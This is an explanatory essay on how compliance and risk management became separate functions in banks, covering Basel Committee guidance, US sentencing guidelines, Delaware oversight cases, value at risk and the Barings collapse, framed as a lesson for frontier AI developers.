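# How compliance and risk management became separate functions in banks, and whether the division suits frontier AI developers

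## What compliance and risk management do in a bank

A large bank employs two groups to oversee its own business. The compliance function advises the bank on the laws, rules and codes that apply to it, and monitors and tests whether the bank follows them. The risk management function identifies, measures and limits the risks the bank takes, and challenges the people who take them. Neither group is meant to bring in revenue. Both can object to what the lenders and traders want to do, and can go to the board of directors if their objections are ignored.

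Compliance and risk management have different origins, and banks still differ in how they organise them. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same choice, because rules cover only part of what could go wrong with their products.

Much of the shared vocabulary comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets global standards for keeping banks safe. Its decisions have no legal force, and each member country turns them into law or guidance in its own way. The Committee's *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), a draft released for comment in February, collects its existing guidance in one place and is meant to add no new expectations. The chapter on governance is based largely on principles from 2015, and the chapter on compliance largely on a paper from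 2005.

### One loan, two sets of questions

Suppose a bank wants to sell a new loan to small firms. Each firm borrows £200,000 for five years, at an interest rate that moves with the central bank's rate but has a floor of 4% and a ceiling of 8%. If the central bank's rate drops to 1%, the firm still pays 4%. A firm that repays early owes a break fee, which can run to tens of thousands of pounds. The bank hopes to lend a total of £1 billion to 5,000 firms.

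When a bank wants to sell a bakery a loan that includes what amounts to a bet on interest rates, compliance staff first check whether the bank's licence covers the product. They then consider whether the bakery's owner would understand the break fee, and whether the salesperson is giving suitable advice or just earning a commission. They also check that someone has verified who really owns the bakery, so that the bank does not end up moving money for criminals. The Basel Committee's *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005) lists what compliance rules usually cover: market conduct, conflicts of interest, fair treatment of customers, suitable advice, money laundering and terrorist financing, and sometimes tax.

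Risk managers want to know how much the bank could lose. In an ordinary year, perhaps 2% of the borrowers fail and the bank recovers 60% of what they owe, so it loses £8 million against £25 million of income. In a bad recession, 15% might fail and the bank might recover only 40%, so it would lose £90 million.

They also ask how the loan would add to the risks the bank already holds. If the same recession would cost the bank £60 million on its older loans to small firms, the losses would arrive together, so the relevant figure is the combined £150 million. They also ask whether the bank should offer the loan at all. Central banks tend to cut rates in a recession, so the 4% floor would take effect when borrowers can least afford it, and more of them might fail than the bank's past experience suggests.

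A bank should discuss both sets of questions in the same meeting. The Basel Committee's draft chapter *Corporate governance* (2026) says that a bank should assess a new product under a variety of scenarios and delay the launch if its risk, compliance, technology and business staff lack the tools or expertise to handle it. Compliance staff should also sit on the bank's new-products committee, if it has one. Even if compliance approves the product, the risk managers still have to assess the £150 million, and compliance still has to consider the baker when the estimated loss is acceptable.

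### Four cases

Since a product can be lawful or unlawful, and safe or dangerous for the bank, there are four combinations.

| Case | A version of the loan | Who should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful and safe | The bank lends £50 million to sound firms that understand the terms | Nobody: both functions should let it through |
| Lawful and dangerous | Staff do every check properly, and the bank lends the full £1 billion to restaurants and hotels at the top of a boom | Risk management |
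| Unlawful and harmless | A clerk skips the identity check on a bakery whose owner turns out to be honest and repays in full | Compliance |
| Unlawful and dangerous | Sales staff skip identity checks to hit their targets, and hundreds of the borrowers are shell companies that vanish with the money | Both |

Loans that are lawful but dangerous show why a bank needs more than compliance. An examiner who went through the files would find no breach. Only someone whose job is to ask how much the bank could lose, and who has the standing to press the point while the loans are still profitable, is likely to stop them. This is also the case most relevant to AI developers.

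The honest baker's case was harmless only in that the bank got its money back. A regulator who finds the missing check can still fine the bank, and a bank that skipped one check may have skipped thousands. Compliance staff therefore treat the breach as a risk even though it caused no loss.

When a loan is both unlawful and risky, two functions should handle it better than one, but they may handle it worse if risk managers see rising loan losses, compliance officers see incomplete paperwork, and nobody connects the two. The Basel Committee's draft warns of this problem in organisations generally, where "silos" stop information from spreading and lead people to make decisions in isolation.

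The table also doesn't show whom a risk threatens. Risk managers in a bank mostly measure the bank's own losses. If a bank sells a loan with accurate documents to a baker who doesn't understand the break fee for repaying early, the loan may be lawful and safe for the bank but ruinous for the baker. In 2005 the Basel Committee wanted banks to observe the spirit of the law as well as its letter, and warned that a bank that ignores its effect on customers can seriously damage its reputation without breaking any law. Supervisors later called this kind of harm conduct risk and argued over which function should be responsible for it.

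### Lawyers, auditors and the three lines

The legal department interprets the law, drafts contracts and defends the bank in disputes. Its work overlaps with compliance, and banks divide the two differently. In one arrangement the Committee described in 2005, lawyers advise management on what the rules mean and write guidance for staff, while the compliance department monitors whether staff follow it and reports to management. For the small-firm loan, a lawyer would write the break-fee clause, and a compliance officer would later listen to recorded sales calls to check whether anyone had explained it.

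Internal audit checks the work of compliance and risk management. Auditors pull a sample of loan files afterwards and ask whether compliance really tested the sales calls and whether the risk managers' figures reached the board. They report to the board or its audit committee and take no part in designing or running the controls they examine.

Banks usually organise this work as three lines of defence. The lending business is the first line. It takes the risk, owns it, and has to manage it day to day. Risk management and compliance are the second line and oversee the business independently. Internal audit is the third and gives the board an independent view of the other two. Who owns the risk matters more than the order of the lines. A lending manager cannot treat bad loans as the risk department's problem, because the lending business made them.

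The Basel Committee and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, differ on how independent the second line can be. The Committee's draft groups risk management, compliance and internal audit together as "control functions", with a responsibility independent from management. The IIA's revised Three Lines Model treats the lines as roles rather than organisational units, and allows first-line and second-line roles to blend. Under this model, only internal audit is independent, while second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge form part of management's decisions.

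The auditors' argument is reasonable, although they have an interest in making it. A chief risk officer (CRO), the executive who heads risk management, takes part in decisions on strategy and new products, and it is awkward to criticise a loan after approving it. The Committee notes that, for this reason, some banks let the CRO veto large loans but not approve them.

Compliance officers had a different complaint about the 2013 version of the model. According to *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement*, a post on a blog for the compliance profession, it put the whole compliance function in the second line and so overlooked the senior management role that American sentencing and prosecution guidelines describe for compliance officers.

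### Risk appetite and risk limits

A bank has to take risks to make loans, so its board decides in advance how much risk to accept, and of what types. This is the bank's risk appetite. It should be lower than the bank's risk capacity, which is the most risk the bank could bear given its capital, its controls and its regulators' demands. Risk limits apply the appetite to particular businesses within the bank by setting a numerical ceiling on the risk each can take.

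Suppose the invented bank's board decides to accept losses of up to £400 million on all its lending in a severe recession. The CRO divides that sum among the businesses and allots £120 million to lending to small firms. The older loans already use £60 million of the allotment and the new ones would add £90 million, so the plan is £30 million over. The bank can shrink the programme from £1 billion to about £667 million, which would reduce the recession loss on the new loans to £60 million. It can also pay someone else to take on part of the risk, or the business can ask for an exception. The Basel Committee expects risk managers to report material exceptions to the board and to keep monitoring the position. On a trading desk, the limit may instead cap value at risk, a statistical estimate of how much a portfolio could lose.

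The Committee also wants banks to decide in advance who is told when somebody breaches a risk limit, when the board is told, and what discipline follows for excessive risk-taking. The written statement of risk appetite should also cover reputation, conduct, money laundering and unethical practices, in words rather than numbers. Compliance staff would regard several of these as their responsibility.

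### Three meanings of "separate"

People who say that compliance or risk management must be separate can mean any of three things, and the guidance treats them very differently.

Supervisors insist that both functions be separate from the business. Risk managers should have no part in generating revenue. Compliance staff may sit among the lenders, and may even report to the lending manager, provided they also report to the head of compliance. Their pay should not depend on the results of the business they oversee, although a bonus tied to the whole bank's results is generally acceptable. They can still have close daily contact with the business, which the Committee thinks helps them find problems early.

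Supervisors also insist that compliance and risk management be separate from internal audit. Auditors review the work of both functions, and they cannot do so honestly if they also did the work.

The guidance is much looser on whether compliance and risk management should be separate from each other. In a 2005 paper, the Basel Committee described compliance as "a core risk management activity" and accepted that some banks might put it inside the function for operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. Other banks might keep the two functions apart and require them to cooperate. *Compliance functions* (2026), the Committee's draft chapter updating the 2005 paper, still allows parts of compliance to sit within an operational risk group or a wider risk management group.

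The companion draft on governance, however, discourages "dual hatting", where one executive holds two posts, for both the CRO and the head of compliance. Read literally, this means a large bank may house the two staffs together but should have a different person lead each. Smaller banks get some leeway. So when a bank reports that its compliance function is independent, it probably means that compliance is separate from the lenders and the auditors, and a reader still cannot tell whether compliance reports to the CRO.

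### Rules and judgment

Under the Committee's draft, compliance staff monitor whether the bank keeps to laws, regulations, codes and policies, while risk managers look for emerging risks and challenge decisions. This partly supports the common summary that compliance follows rules and risk management exercises judgment. But the summary needs to be tested against what the two functions have actually done, and even the small-firm loan does not fit it neatly.

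Compliance staff use judgement constantly. A rule can require suitable advice, but staff must still decide whether a particular loan suited a particular customer. They also can't test everything, so the Basel Committee tells them to base their programme on risk, which means deciding which breaches would matter most. The standards they apply go beyond binding law and include what the Committee calls "broader standards of integrity and ethical conduct".

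Risk managers also spend much of their time enforcing rules. Setting the £120 million limit took judgment, but once it is in force, a lending manager who exceeds it without permission has broken a rule, even if he has good reasons for thinking the recession will not come.

A better way to distinguish the two functions may be by who can change the rules. If the board decides that the new loans are worth the risk, it can raise the limit to £150 million at its next meeting, but it cannot vote to stop identifying customers. This distinction does not always hold, because compliance staff also enforce the bank's internal code of conduct, which the bank wrote itself.

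## How US criminal sentencing and directors' duties created compliance programmes

American companies built compliance programmes largely as a legal defence. A company could point to its programme as evidence to a regulator, prosecutor or judge that it had tried to stop its staff from breaking the law.

Securities brokers have had a defence of this kind since 1964, when a statute allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to punish a brokerage firm for failing to supervise an employee who broke securities law. The statute protects a firm that had procedures likely to prevent and detect the violation, and that followed them with no reason to think they were failing. To use this defence, a firm needed procedures, and somebody to run them, before the violation happened.

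The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and report large cash transactions, so that investigators could trace criminal money. In January 1987 the federal banking regulators directly ordered every bank to adopt a written programme for complying with the Act. The bank's board had to approve the programme, which had to include internal controls, independent testing, staff training and a named person responsible for day-to-day compliance. But the rule covered only one area of law, so a bank could satisfy it without monitoring for bribery or price-fixing.

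Melwani (2015), in *Refining Compliance Within Large Banking Organizations in a Post SR 08-8 World*, dates modern compliance to 1977, when Congress banned bribing foreign officials and companies began to monitor their staff for it. But Melwani ranks the federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 as the most important development, because they gave companies their first significant incentive to create a formal compliance programme.

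### How a judge sets the fine

Under American federal law, a company is generally guilty of the crimes its employees commit on its behalf, even if it has a compliance programme. However, the programme can affect the punishment.

In the early 1980s Congress worried that white-collar criminals were paying fines small enough to write off as a cost of doing business. In 1984 it created the US Sentencing Commission to write sentencing rules for federal judges. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), the Commission's own history of the rules, describes a first draft from 1986 that offered two ways to fine a company. A judge could base the fine on how blameworthy the company was and what it could pay, or on how much harm it did and how likely it was to get caught. Witnesses first raised the idea of credit for compliance programmes at hearings after a 1988 discussion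 paper. The guidelines took effect in November 1991.

The judge starts with a base fine, which measures how serious the crime was. It is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offence levels, the company's gain from the crime, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The table in the current edition of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) lists $10 million for an offence at level 28.

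The judge then calculates a culpability score, which measures blame. Every company starts with 5 points. The judge adds up to 5 more if people in authority took part in the crime or tolerated it, with the largest additions for the largest companies. Similar past misconduct, violating a court order and obstructing justice also add points.

The judge subtracts 3 points if the company had an effective compliance programme when the crime took place. The judge also subtracts 5 points if the company promptly reported its own crime, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility, 2 if it only cooperated and accepted responsibility, or 1 if it only accepted responsibility.

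Each score has a minimum and maximum multiplier, which the judge applies to the base fine. At 5 points the multipliers are 1 and 2, so a base fine of $10 million produces a range of $10 million to $20 million. An effective programme lowers the score to 2 and the multipliers to 0.4 and 0.8, which reduces the range to $4 million to $8 million.

| Company with a $10 million base fine | Score | Multipliers | Range |
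|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 staff, a senior executive took part, no programme | 10 | 2.00 to 4.00 | $20–40 million |
| No adjustments | 5 | 1.00 to 2.00 | $10–20 million |
| Effective programme | 2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | $4–8 million |
| Effective programme, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $0.5–2 million |
| No programme, but reported itself in time, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $0.5–2 million |

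The judge then adds any profit from the crime that the company has not paid back, but the total fine cannot exceed the statutory maximum.

The last row shows that a company can reach the bottom of the scale without a compliance programme. But a company can only report a crime it has discovered, so a programme that finds the crime before the government does may be worth more than its 3 points.

### What counts as an effective programme

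The 1991 guidelines described an effective programme only in their commentary. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress told the Commission to make sure the rules were tough enough, and in 2004 the Commission turned the description into a guideline of its own and strengthened it. A company now needs, at a minimum:

1. standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime;
2. a board that understands and oversees the programme, a senior executive with overall responsibility for it, and someone to run it who has adequate resources, authority and direct access to the board;
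3. reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of illegal conduct out of positions of authority;
4. training for directors and executives as well as ordinary staff;
5. monitoring and auditing, regular evaluation of the programme, and a way for staff to report crimes without fear of retaliation;
6. incentives to follow the programme and discipline for those who don't;
7. a proper response when it finds a crime, including repairs to the programme itself.

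The company must also promote a culture of ethical conduct and periodically assess the risk that its staff will commit crimes. For instance, if its salespeople can set their own prices, it should have controls against price-fixing.

This risk assessment is narrow because the guideline defines a compliance programme as one "designed to prevent and detect criminal conduct". A bank could meet all seven requirements and still make lawful but dangerous loans.

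In 2010 the Commission gave companies a reason to let compliance officers speak directly to the board. Until then, a large company automatically lost the 3 points if a senior executive was involved in the crime. Such a company can now keep them if the programme discovered the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, the company promptly told the authorities, and nobody running the programme was involved. The person who runs the programme must also have express authority to speak to the board, or one of its committees, promptly about any suspected crime and at least once a year about how the programme is working. The rule does not specify whom that person reports to the rest of the time, and banks still argue about this.

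The latest change matters to banks because the law requires them to have a programme to prevent money laundering. Until November 2025, the guidelines suggested that a judge might set a fine above the normal range if a company lacked a programme the law required. The Commission deleted that provision along with others that allowed departures from the range. Judges must still consider the lack of a required programme when they choose a fine within the range, and must put the company on probation if it still has no programme at sentencing.

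### Eleven companies in thirty years

Very few companies have earned the reduction. Grilli and colleagues counted 4,946 organisations that federal courts sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021. Judges applied the fine rules to only 2,421 of them, partly because the rules exclude environmental crimes and several other kinds of offence. Only 11 received the 3-point reduction for an effective programme, and none had reported its own crime.

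About 90% of the convicted organisations had no compliance programme, which the Commission takes as a sign that lacking one may contribute to prosecution. The figures are weak evidence for that because they include only convicted organisations, 70% of which had fewer than 50 employees. A firm of that size may well have no compliance programme whether or not it breaks the law. Moreover, in fiscal 2021, 58% of the convicted organisations had some kind of programme.

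A better explanation for the tiny number may be that companies with good programmes seldom reach sentencing. In 1999 Eric Holder, then deputy attorney general, announced that federal prosecutors would consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it. Prosecutors can also defer a case and later drop it if the company reforms, as they did with HSBC after 2012. A bank could lose licences and customers after a conviction, so avoiding the charge is worth far more to it than a discount on the fine.

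Under the Justice Department's guidance, prosecutors ask whether a programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith, and whether it works in practice. A revision in September 2024 added questions about how companies manage the risks of the artificial intelligence they use. In May 2025 the Department's Criminal Division promised not to prosecute companies that report their own crimes, cooperate fully and fix the causes, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Like the sentencing guidelines, this policy gives the greatest reward to companies that find the crime before the authorities do.

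Companies responded by hiring compliance officers. Their number in the United States rose from 198,000 in 2011 to 291,000 in 2021, according to official statistics that Grilli and colleagues cite, although the category also includes people who inspect licences and permits.

It is harder to say whether all this reduced crime. Melwani describes the worry that companies would adopt programmes to look legitimate without changing what they did. Sincere companies also faced a risk, because a good programme produces records of wrongdoing that the government or a private plaintiff could use against them.

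### Why directors began to care

The company pays the fine, so directors had less reason to worry about their own money until 1996. That year a court in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, reconsidered what directors owed to shareholders.

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had no duty to set up a "corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. Caremark, a health-care company, later paid about $250 million to settle government claims over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented the losses, and brought a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

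The directors agreed a settlement and paid nothing themselves. But in approving it, Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's corporate cases, read the 1963 decision narrowly. He reasoned that any rational director acting in good faith would take the sentencing guidelines into account, because they reduced penalties so much for companies that caught crime early. Partly for this reason, he concluded that directors had a duty to try to make sure the company had a reasonable system for getting information to the board.

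Directors could meet this duty fairly easily. According to Wachtell Lipton's *Risk Management and the Board of Directors* (2009), they are liable only for a "sustained or systemic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to have a reporting system.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the test to AmSouth, a regional bank in the American South. AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to file reports of suspicious activity. Two customers had been running a Ponzi scheme through accounts at the bank. Shareholders sued fifteen current and former directors, and the court affirmed the dismissal of the case (Richards, Layton & Finger, *The AmSouth Litigation*, 2006).

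AmSouth already had a Bank Secrecy Act officer and a compliance department, and its board received reports on their work. The system failed, but the directors had set it up and had no clear warning that it was failing. The court judged them by that effort and, as Gibson Dunn (2006) noted, refused to second-guess them merely because employees had later done something wrong. A programme too weak for the bank's regulators could therefore still be good enough to protect its directors.

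The court also placed oversight within the duty of loyalty, which requires directors to act in good faith for the company. This makes a case harder to win, because shareholders must show that directors knew they were neglecting their duty. But if shareholders succeed, the directors may have to pay damages, because a Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

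### Why Citigroup's losses were different

The US bank Citigroup lost heavily on subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with poor credit. Its shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had ignored warnings and failed to monitor the risk. In February 2009 Chancellor William Chandler dismissed all but one of their claims. The remaining claim concerned a $68 million package for Charles Prince, the departing chief executive, rather than the directors' oversight.

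Citigroup had a board committee for audit and risk management, so the shareholders could not claim that it had no oversight system. They relied instead on warning signs. Wachtell Lipton's *Chancery Court Affirms Business Judgment Rule Protection* (2009) pointed out that these were mainly press reports and events outside the bank. Such signs might show that the housing market was getting worse, but not that anyone at Citigroup was breaking the law or that the directors knew their controls had failed.

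Chandler thought the shareholders were really complaining about business decisions that had turned out badly. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and with no personal interest in the result. The rule exists because a loss is poor evidence of a bad decision. Suppose a bank makes a loan with a 90% chance of earning £10 million and a 10% chance of losing £30 million. The loan earns £6 million on average, so the directors may be right to approve it. If it fails, a judge sees the loss and has to guess what the odds looked like beforehand.

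Crime doesn't raise that difficulty in the same way, because a board can properly accept a risk but has no authority to accept a crime. Directors who learn of a crime are supposed to stop it, even if it is profitable.

Lawyers disagreed about how far directors' duty of oversight still covered business risk after the Citigroup ruling. Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit* interprets the ruling to mean that directors are not personally liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks unless they act in bad faith. Gentile and Christensen (2009), whose law firm took part in the case, argue in *In re Citigroup* that the court recognised a duty to oversee business risk for the first time and, in the same opinion, made it nearly impossible to enforce. Under either reading, directors are unlikely to be held liable for failing to monitor business risk.

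### Should the duty cover risk management?

Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought the courts were wrong to limit the board's duty to law-breaking. In *Caremark and enterprise risk management*, he argues that nothing in the doctrine or its purpose requires that limit. The Caremark opinion referred to informing the board about "business performance" as well as legal compliance. He reasons that shareholders lose money whether the cause is law-breaking or business risk, and that the board can set up a system to warn it of both. He cites a 2002 survey in which 43% of directors said that their boards had no process for managing risk, or an ineffective one.

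He accepts that risk management and legal compliance differ in degree. Risk management was still developing, so judges had no settled standard to apply, and its benefits were less certain. It is also hard to separate from risk-taking, which the business judgment rule protects. He would therefore hold directors liable only under a modified Caremark test, aimed at boards that adopt no risk management programme or ignore clear warnings.

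Defenders of the business judgment rule reply that even this could go too far. Gibson Dunn (2009) welcomed Citigroup for recognising that liability for "wrong" business decisions would cripple directors. Law firms that advise boards have an interest in saying so, but the worry is fair. After any large loss, a shareholder's lawyer can find a newspaper article that predicted it, and directors who expect to be held liable for bad luck will turn down risks that shareholders want them to take.

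Bainbridge's narrower version mostly holds up against this reply, because a court can see whether a bank had risk limits, and whether anyone told the board about breaches, without deciding whether the limits were wise. His proposal would not have helped Citigroup's shareholders much, though, since the bank had a risk committee and still lost the money. He later became warier of extending the duty. Bainbridge's *Don’t Compound the Caremark Mistake by Extending it to ESG Oversight* (2021) repeats the point about doctrine, but its title shows that he opposes extending Caremark to environmental and social issues that no law yet covers.

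### Ice cream, aircraft and hackers

The courts have since made the duty stricter, mostly where a product can kill people and the law regulates its safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers dealt with food inspectors, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The court said that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that the board had to make its own effort to monitor it. The Court of Chancery took the same approach in 2021, when it allowed a suit alleging that Boeing's directors had failed to oversee aircraft safety to proceed after two crashes killed 346 people.

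In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty to executives. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused its former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers, like directors, must set up ways to learn of problems and report warning signs, though usually only in their own area. He thought a chief compliance officer would probably have to monitor the whole company. A CRO presumably owes the same duty for risk, but after Citigroup it is unclear what shareholders could recover from a CRO for losses from lawful business.

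The closest test since Citigroup was a shareholder suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers had hidden malicious code in its software updates, which up to 18,000 customers installed. The shareholders argued that cybersecurity was as critical to a software company as food safety was to Blue Bell. The Court of Chancery agreed that cybersecurity was critical but dismissed the suit in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2023. Blue Bell and Boeing had been subject to safety laws, but SolarWinds' shareholders could not identify a cybersecurity law that the directors had let the company break, and nothing suggested that the directors had acted in bad faith.

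## How trading losses and risk models created the chief risk officer

Banks built the risk management function because, by the early 1990s, their senior managers could no longer tell how much their traders might lose. Judges and prosecutors had little to do with the function's rise.

Until then a manager could learn a good deal from the accounts. If a bank had lent a steel company $100 million, the loan was recorded at $100 million, and the bank could lose no more than that and the interest. A manager could learn much less from the accounts about derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, an exchange rate or a share price.

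Suppose a bank agrees to pay a customer 6% a year on $100 million for ten years, and to receive whatever the short-term market rate turns out to be. This is an interest rate swap. Nobody lends the $100 million, which is used only to calculate the payments. The swap is worth nothing to either side on the first day, so the balance sheet doesn't change. If the going rate for such swaps then falls to 5%, the bank is paying $1 million a year more than it would under a new contract, and it has lost about $7.7 million.

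Knowing the size of the contract doesn't help much either, because a second swap could cancel the loss or double it, depending on its direction. If a trader in London holds one swap and a trader in New York holds the other, neither may know which effect the second swap has. Options are even harder to assess, because their sensitivity to the market changes as the market moves.

### Two documents from 1993

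In July 1993 the Group of Thirty, a private body of senior bankers, officials and economists, published a study of derivatives with 24 recommendations for the industry and its regulators. Dealers wrote much of it. Mark Brickell of J.P. Morgan, a member of the working group, argued in *Effective Risk Management in the Investment Firm* that derivatives carry the same risks as other instruments and that the danger lies in how people use them. The group wanted dealers to value their portfolios at market prices every day, measure market risk with a method called value at risk (VaR), and have a risk management function independent of the traders.

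David Mullins, then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, discussed the study's recommendations in *Remarks on the Global Derivatives Study Sponsored by the Group of Thirty* (1993). He pointed out that most users of derivatives and many dealers fell short of them, and that the study offered no means of making these firms improve. He also noted a survey finding that senior managers worried about their own lack of understanding and about relying too heavily on a few specialists.

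Mullins supported an independent risk function but saw two difficulties with it. According to the study, risk managers rarely took part in actual decisions to take risk, and he asked how they could be independent if they took part at all. He also asked how a bank should pay them, since the best will leave to become traders if they get no share of the profits from risk-taking, but a share gives them a reason to approve the trades. Pay was probably less of a problem for compliance officers, because someone who knew the money-laundering rules could not usually earn far more as a trader.

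The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, turned similar ideas into supervisory guidance that October. In *Risk Management of Financial Derivatives* (1993), it told banks to set up an independent unit, or at least appoint an independent person, to measure and report risk and check the bank's positions against its limits. The unit should have enough authority to direct important trading decisions if circumstances required. Large dealers had to work towards adding up their risks across all their branches. The OCC accepted that this would take considerable time and money.

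The OCC required the people who measured risk to be independent of the traders, but it let banks decide where they sat. Their unit could be part of "a more general operations, compliance, or risk management unit", so a bank could have put them in its compliance department and still met the requirement. In the same circular, the OCC also expected sales staff to know the products well enough to notice when a customer might not understand the risks, which banks would later treat as a matter of conduct.

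Five years later, an OCC official still called the Group of Thirty's report "a very solid template", according to American Banker's *Landmark Derivatives Guide By Group of 30*.

### How value at risk works

VaR is the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a set period with a set probability. Take a portfolio worth $100 million with a daily volatility of 1%, meaning that the standard deviation of its daily returns is 1%. If the returns follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero, then on 99% of days the loss will be smaller than 2.33 standard deviations:

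One-day 99% VaR = 2.33 × 1% × $100 million = $2.33 million

The bank should therefore lose more than $2.33 million on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year.

Over ten days, some of the gains and losses offset each other. If each day's return is independent of the one before, volatility grows with the square root of time, and the square root of ten is about 3.16:

Ten-day 99% VaR = $2.33 million × 3.16 = about $7.4 million

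The method appealed to senior managers because it measured the risk of every kind of trading in the same unit. Suppose a bond desk and a currency desk each have a one-day VaR of $2.33 million. If their returns are unrelated, the two desks together have a VaR of about $3.3 million. If they always rise and fall together, the figure is $4.66 million, and if one always gains what the other loses, it is zero. A chief executive who didn't know how to price an option could still read the combined figure each evening, compare it with a limit, and ask why it had risen.

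### What the figure leaves out

The arithmetic assumes that returns follow the bell curve, that volatility and correlations stay as they were in the past, that each day is independent of the last, and that the bank holds the same positions throughout. Market returns have "fat tails", meaning that very large moves happen much more often than the bell curve implies. Correlations can also change abruptly. If the bond and currency desks' returns looked unrelated in calm years but fall together in a crisis, the bank's real VaR is $4.66 million when its managers think it is $3.3 million.

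Even if all its assumptions hold, a 99% VaR doesn't measure how large losses could be on the worst 1% of days. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a market crash, earning $300,000 on most days but losing $50 million on one day in 200. Because the chance of any loss is only 0.5%, his one-day 99% VaR is zero. If his managers rely on a VaR limit alone, he can double his position without breaching it.

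Mullins thought VaR was the best available approach but questioned its one-day period, because a bank may be unable to sell a large position in a day without pushing the price down. Banks usually address these weaknesses with stress tests, which estimate what they would lose in a particular disaster, however unlikely.

Some supervisors also worried about the people who ran the models. American Banker's *Comptroller counsels caution with derivatives* reproduced a speech the Comptroller gave about a year after the OCC's circular. He advised bankers to find somebody who could explain a model in ordinary financial terms. He thought a person who had to rely on mathematical symbols probably didn't understand the model's limitations.

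### A new title and a free model

James Lam became the first person with the formal title of chief risk officer in 1993, at GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric. He borrowed the idea from the title of chief information officer, which companies already used for the executive in charge of technology. In Insurance Business' *A risk manager's rise to the C-suite and the boardroom*, Lam recalls suggesting the title himself and putting it on his business card.

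Lam's job was broader than that of a modern CRO. He led all the middle and back office functions of GE Capital Markets Services, including business strategy, finance, technology and operations as well as risk management and oversight of trading, according to Stanford Law School's biographical page *James Lam*. Supervisors now discourage CROs from combining roles in this way.

The models spread quickly after J.P. Morgan gave one away. Dennis Weatherstone, its chief executive and a contributor to the Group of Thirty study, had wanted a short report each afternoon on how much the whole bank could lose by the next day. In October 1994 the bank published its method under the name RiskMetrics, with regularly updated estimates of volatilities and correlations for hundreds of market prices and rates. The method gave recent days more weight than older ones, so the estimates rose quickly when markets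 became turbulent. A smaller bank could calculate its VaR without collecting years of price data. But it also adopted J.P. Morgan's assumptions, and firms that use similar models are likely to cut their positions at the same time.

### Barings

Barings, the oldest merchant bank in London, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, lost more than £800 million. He had bet mainly on Japanese shares, while his superiors believed he was earning almost riskless profits from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Leeson was able to hide the losses in an account meant for trading errors because he also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades. The bank's internal auditors had criticised this arrangement in 1994, but Barings left it in place.

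A VaR model would not have caught Leeson, because it calculates risk from the positions on a bank's books. His reported positions almost cancelled each other out, so his VaR would have been tiny. Someone could have caught him without a model by asking why a trader who reported so little risk needed London to keep sending him hundreds of millions of pounds.

Barings is therefore stronger evidence for independence than for better mathematics, because who recorded the trades mattered more than who calculated the risk. The case also doesn't fit neatly under compliance or risk management, since Leeson broke the law and bankrupted the bank with the same trades. A compliance officer might have objected to one man both making and recording trades, and a risk manager might have objected to the size of the payments.

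Supervisors responded by putting more responsibility on directors. Later in 1995, a Federal Reserve letter to examiners required directors to monitor risk management and set limits on risk-taking, as American Banker's *Federal Reserve Widens Scrutiny of Derivatives* reported. The letter also covered risks outside the trading room.

### The Basel rule of 1996

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision made the risk measurers part of banking regulation. Its capital rules of 1988 required banks to fund themselves partly with shareholders' money and similar resources, which could absorb losses on loans. In 1993 it proposed to extend the rules to trading losses, using a standard formula. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the Committee agreed, on conditions set out in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996). A bank had to calculate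 a ten-day 99% VaR every day, from at least a year of data, and hold capital equal to the previous day's VaR or three times the average over the past 60 business days, whichever was higher.

For the $100 million portfolio, if its risk stays constant, the charge is 3 × $7.4 million, or about $22 million.

Some banks complained that a multiplier of three was too high for models as precise as theirs. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision replied that a model might be wrong for five reasons: fat tails, sudden changes in volatility and correlation, trading during the day that end-of-day figures miss, exceptional events, and shortcuts in valuing complicated instruments such as options. The Committee judged that three gave a reasonable cushion, but did not derive the number from these reasons.

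The conditions also covered how the bank organised itself. A month before publication, SUNS (1995), a news service on trade and development, listed the main ones: an independent risk control unit, active involvement by the board and senior managers, a model that the bank used in its daily risk management, and rigorous stress tests. The daily-use condition meant that a bank could not build a model just to satisfy its supervisor.

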